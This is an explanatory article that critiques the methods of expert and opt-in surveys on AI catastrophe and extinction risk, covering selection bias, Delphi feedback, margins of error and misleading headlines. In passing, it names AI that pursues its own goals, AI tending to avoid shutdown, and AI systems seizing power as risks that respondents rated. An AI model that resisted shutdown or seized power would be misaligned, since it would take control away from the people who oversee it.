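In the press release, Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. That comparison needs more caution than he gave it, because the paper describes its percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and an unknown part of each percentage reflects financial losses.

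### Who joined the panel

The researchers invited 826 people who were on a list of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts or had been nominated by colleagues, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panelists, 40% of the panel, presumably came through a public self-nomination form or outreach in professional networks. Nobody knows how many people saw those appeals and ignored them, so this part of the panel has no response rate, as in an opt-in poll.

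Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They therefore know more about the 24 risks than a typical machine-learning researcher does, but people who consider such risks negligible seldom study them for a living. Only nine panelists worked at leading AI companies.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own area. Because different people rated each risk, a higher average could mean that the technology is more dangerous or that the specialists who rated it were more anxious. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth in severity among the people who rated it, but eighth when all 272 experts chose their top three concerns from the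 full list.

The paper also warns that its experts have no record of accurate forecasts, and that superforecasters often give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes. It calls its results "broadly consistent" with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude", a standard by which 21.5% would be consistent with about 2%. Forecasters in tournaments gave only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments' definition of catastrophe required 800 million deaths, so the gap doesn't show which group was better calibrated.

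### When experts see one another's answers

Between rounds, the researchers showed the experts charts of everyone's ratings, along with the comments and AI-generated summaries of them. The experts could then revise their own ratings. Suppose that five people start far apart and then move halfway towards the center of the group:

| | Answers | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% | 21% | 60 points |
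| After moving halfway to the mean | 10.5%, 13%, 15.5%, 25.5%, 40.5% | 21% | 30 points |
| After moving halfway to the median | 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 20%, 35% | 15.5% | 30 points |

The spread halves in both cases, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A confidence interval calculated from the later answers would be half as wide, and it would wrongly treat those answers as independent. Ezra Karger distrusted a significance test in his own tournament for the same reason. The intervals in the 2026 study may therefore be too narrow, even as a measure of chance variation.

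People can also have good reasons to revise an answer. They may have misread a definition or overlooked an argument, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous. One expert gave competitive dynamics a more severe rating after reading comments that traced serious accidents to races between companies. Another, who rated overreliance, kept the original estimate after reading the comments. But feedback can spread a mistake. A confident comment that losses of $20 billion a year count as catastrophic might have persuaded other experts to read the scale that way.

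Saeri and colleagues report that after three rounds, experts still differed sharply over how much probability to give catastrophe, the top level of severity, especially for dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI that pursues its own goals. The 21.5% is an average of those conflicting views. They set a formal test of consensus for their questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not for severity.

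## Polls of a few dozen people who chose to answer

Saeri and colleagues recruited about 40% of their panel through public appeals and professional networks. Several much smaller polls of AI researchers and AI safety specialists recruited most or all of their respondents in similar ways. Statisticians call a group recruited this way an **opt-in sample**. Its members volunteered or came through acquaintances, and nobody wrote to everyone on a full list of the group being studied.

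In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to people working on long-term AI risk. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, surveyed attendees beforehand. A month later Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a talk at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that Field emailed to AI experts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of AI researchers by the online publication Cybernews.

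| Poll | Who was invited | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | About 117 people at or recently at six organizations | 44 | The chance that the future will have "drastically less" value than it might have had, because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | Median 30%, mean about 40% |
| Summit | Attendees | 59 who agreed to publication | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25%, mean 34% |
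| Kestin and Soares | About 180 people at the talk | 129 before it, 89 of them also after it | AI Impacts' general variant, plus "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" | Median between 40% and 60% before the talk |
| Field | 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | Agreement that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
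| Cybernews | Authors of AI papers and preprints | 103 | Whether to slow, pause or maintain the development of frontier AI | 39.2% slow, 15.7% pause, 25.5% maintain |

(Playtech summarizes the Cybernews question without quoting it.)

Three of the questions in the table ask for a probability, each of a different outcome. The outcome in Bensinger's question would include a wonderful future that could have been far better. One respondent answered 50% but thought the figure would be nearer 15% on a narrower reading. The Summit question doesn't mention AI, so its 25% also covers nuclear war and pandemics. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

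### A bigger sample from the same circle

If these were random samples, the margin of error for a share near one half would be about 15 percentage points for Bensinger's 44 respondents, 13 for the Summit's 59 and 10 for Cybernews' 103. The 2022 claim about "half of AI researchers" was based on 162 people, but software had picked them at random from a larger group of respondents. The people in the other three polls were not picked at random, so the margins cover only a small part of the possible error.

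Bensinger's response rate was about 38%, nearly four times that of AI Impacts' 2024 round. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because he had to rely on a guess about how many people in an 85-person OpenAI chat channel met his criteria. But most of the selection happened before he sent the survey. He wrote to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other groups, including OpenAI itself and the Future of Humanity Institute, to pass the survey on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics. Even if all 117 had answered, eliminating non-response bias, the results would have described only people who worked on AI risk.

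The Summit's attendees were selected in more ways. They worked on existential risk, the organizers invited them, and they chose to attend, to answer, and to let the organizers publish their answers. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, so chance alone gives the mean a margin of error of about 6 points, or a range of 28% to 40%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 18.3% mean for the general variant in AI Impacts' 2024 round. The wording may explain some of the difference. The Summit question covers every cause, which should raise the answers, but it stops at 2100, which should lower them.

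More answers would not have solved this. Suppose that 50% of the people in some circle hold a view, but only 35% of the wider field do. A poll of the circle is then off by 15 points on average, whatever its size. The typical error combines this bias with the standard error:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

| Answers | Standard error | Margin of error | Typical error as an estimate for the field |
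|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 6.5 points | ±13 points | 16.3 points |
| 5,900 | 0.65 points | ±1.3 points | 15.0 points |

If the poll had a hundred times as many respondents, it would look ten times as precise but still be almost as wrong. It would probably also mislead readers more, since they know to be wary of 59 answers but might trust 5,900.

### Why 50% and 5% are hard to compare

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him. The audience could answer an anonymous survey before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median risk estimate beforehand was in the 40% to 60% band. The mean was 50.5%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its band. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question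 from one that AI Impacts asked in 2023. Respondents who read the original question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between the Harvard audience and the researchers to the audience's self-selection, the different populations, the added clause, the answer bands, and the two years or more between the surveys. They do not claim that the audience knew something the researchers didn't. These factors all changed together, so nobody can measure their separate effects, but it is possible to judge roughly how much some of them could explain.

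The clause told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 50% likely under that assumption might give a lower overall probability because she expects governments to step in. But her overall probability must be at least half the chance she gives to nobody stepping in. To reach 5%, she would have to put that chance at no more than 10%, even if she thought intervention would remove the danger completely. Few people can have been that confident in regulation. A more typical respondent might give even odds of intervention and expect it to cut the risk to 10%, which makes 30% overall. The clause could therefore explain much of the gap, but hardly all of it.

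AI Impacts let people write any number, while the Harvard audience had to choose one of seven bands. No band was more than 20 points wide, so replacing an answer with its midpoint moved it by at most 10 points, and many of these errors would cancel out. The bands may have had a larger effect by influencing which answers people chose. The middle option was "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)", an easy choice for anyone with no idea, and four of the seven options were at 40% or above. People given a blank space don't get this hint about what counts as a normal answer.

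As for the date, AI Impacts published its 2024 results only after the Harvard paper came out. Based on the figures in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the mean for the same question had risen by only about 2 points in 14 months. Opinion could have moved faster in the next 15 months, but it would have had to move about fifteen times as far to reach the Harvard mean.

Another question in the same survey suggests that the audience is a large part of the explanation. Kestin and Soares asked whether people agreed with a 2023 sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two other polls had used the same sentence.

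| Who answered | When | People | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

A difference in wording can't explain these results. Two groups at the same university were more than 50 points apart, although only four of the 89 people at the talk were undergraduates and about half worked outside academia. The two years between the polls may explain some of that gap. But people who attend an evening talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title are an unusual group, and 42 of the 89 said they had already heard or read a great deal about the subject or knew it at expert level.

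After the event, the median moved up one band. The paper's abstract reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the two bands, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a trend weak, but a reporter could have cited the 20% who lowered their estimate as a sign that experts became less worried after hearing the arguments.

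### Concerned and unconcerned in the same survey

Of the five surveys, Field's used the method closest to AI Impacts'. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, and his response rate of about 10% was the same as AI Impacts' in 2024. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and the AI safety researchers at the Cambridge fellowship where he did the project.

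His best-known result is that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", and 42% that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about". A journalist could write an alarming headline from the first number or a calming one from either of the others. If the same people rated all three statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both of the first two, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. These answers are compatible, because someone can consider a danger real and still find the public discussion of it exaggerated.

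Field separates academics, industry staff and safety researchers, which he hopes may reduce the effect of selection. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated "overstated" 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. The difference is large, but the safety group probably had only seven members, since all nine of its published averages are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7, for example). Most of them came from one fellowship, and replacing a few of them could have changed the averages noticeably.

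The abstract also exaggerates one result, stating that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. In the results section, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

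Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, because respondents who knew these terms were less likely to consider the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23 for instrumental convergence, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Selection alone can also produce this pattern. If skeptics who know the literature are tired of the subject and delete the email, the skeptics who respond will look less informed than skeptics in general. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

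### Two headlines from the Cybernews poll

Cybernews ran its poll online from 1 to 9 October 2026, about a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news. Playtech's headline said almost 40% of researchers want to slow the development of advanced AI. A subheading in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* said more than one researcher in two wants to ease off. The summary of Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, said "more than half" favored "slowing or stopping".

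All three used the same answers. The published percentages fit 102 people:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development | 40 | 39.2% |
| Pause it temporarily | 16 | 15.7% |
| Keep the current pace | 26 | 25.5% |
| Anything else | 20 | 19.6% |

"Almost 40%" refers to the 40 people who chose to slow down. "More than half" also includes the 16 who wanted a pause, for a total of 56 people, or 55%. Adding them is reasonable because anyone who wants a pause presumably thinks development is too fast. "Stopping" is less accurate, since those 16 people supported only a temporary halt. Reporting that five in six researchers did not choose a pause would be just as true but would give the opposite impression.

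"More than half" would also have been false if six of the 56 had answered differently. Even if the 102 people had been a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would put the true share between 45% and 65%. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports what the 20 people in the last row answered. If they had no opinion, then 68% of those with an opinion wanted to slow or pause. If they wanted to go faster, the field is more divided than either headline suggests.

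Alliancy opened with another combined figure, reporting that nearly two thirds of the researchers consider a major risk to humanity within five years plausible. According to Playtech, the question was about AI systems that can improve themselves. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk in that time, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only 26% thought that AI could already improve itself, so many of the others may have been judging the risk from systems they did not expect to exist within five years.

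Alliancy also reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. This is very close to the 41% who gave at least 10% on AI Impacts' 100-year variant in 2023, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the two polls asked different questions of different kinds of respondents. Alliancy doesn't define the catastrophe, and by the definition in Saeri and colleagues' study, a $100 billion loss would have been enough.

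### What a poll of one community can show

Bensinger mainly wanted to know the views of the people he wrote to. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would see a more than 10% chance that unsolved technical problems in AI safety would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. In his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations (58%) gave a probability above 10% on a similar question. If the true share had been 80%, a random group of 19 would include 11 or fewer people with that view only about one time in forty. He concluded that opinion had probably shifted since 2017, and that his original claim might have been wrong. The result also gives outsiders a reason to doubt that everyone in AI safety expects disaster.

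The spread of answers was at least as informative as the averages. One respondent answered about 2% to both of Bensinger's questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. Respondents' comments explained some of the differences. One who answered 20% and 90% thought that technical research was necessary but that success also depended on many other things. Bensinger published the answers without names, advised against drawing strong conclusions from them, and pointed out that people's views might have affected whether they responded.

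In the Summit poll, attendees differed far more about the danger of AI than about when it would be able to do most jobs. They gave the year by which they saw an even chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, and half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Their estimates of existential risk ranged from 5% to 95%. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AI capable of that much automation by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing AI systems from seizing power themselves, and the rest leaned towards fewer. A funder who wants to know what this community thinks needs answers from its members, and a random sample of NeurIPS authors would be of little help.

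One reader objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, then given them essays supporting those ideas before polling them. An organizer agreed that the group was selected for its focus on existential risk, but thought that many attendees had completed the survey before reading the essays. The published results include a warning that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve special attention.

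The Harvard survey is most useful for measuring change. Kestin and Soares compared each of the 89 people's answers before and after the event, so they could measure how far this audience moved even though its starting point was unusually high. They acknowledge remaining difficulties, including that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates just after a talk that argued for them. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it, and some may have left because the talk did not convince them.

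Larger surveys can also aim to describe opinion rather than predict anything. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" They write in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power" but in showing how the people closest to the technology see its risks.

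Interviews can involve even fewer people. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety team members are overrepresented. An average of the twelve estimates would therefore mean very little, but the interviewees could explain their views in a way that survey respondents can't. Nanda, for example, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.
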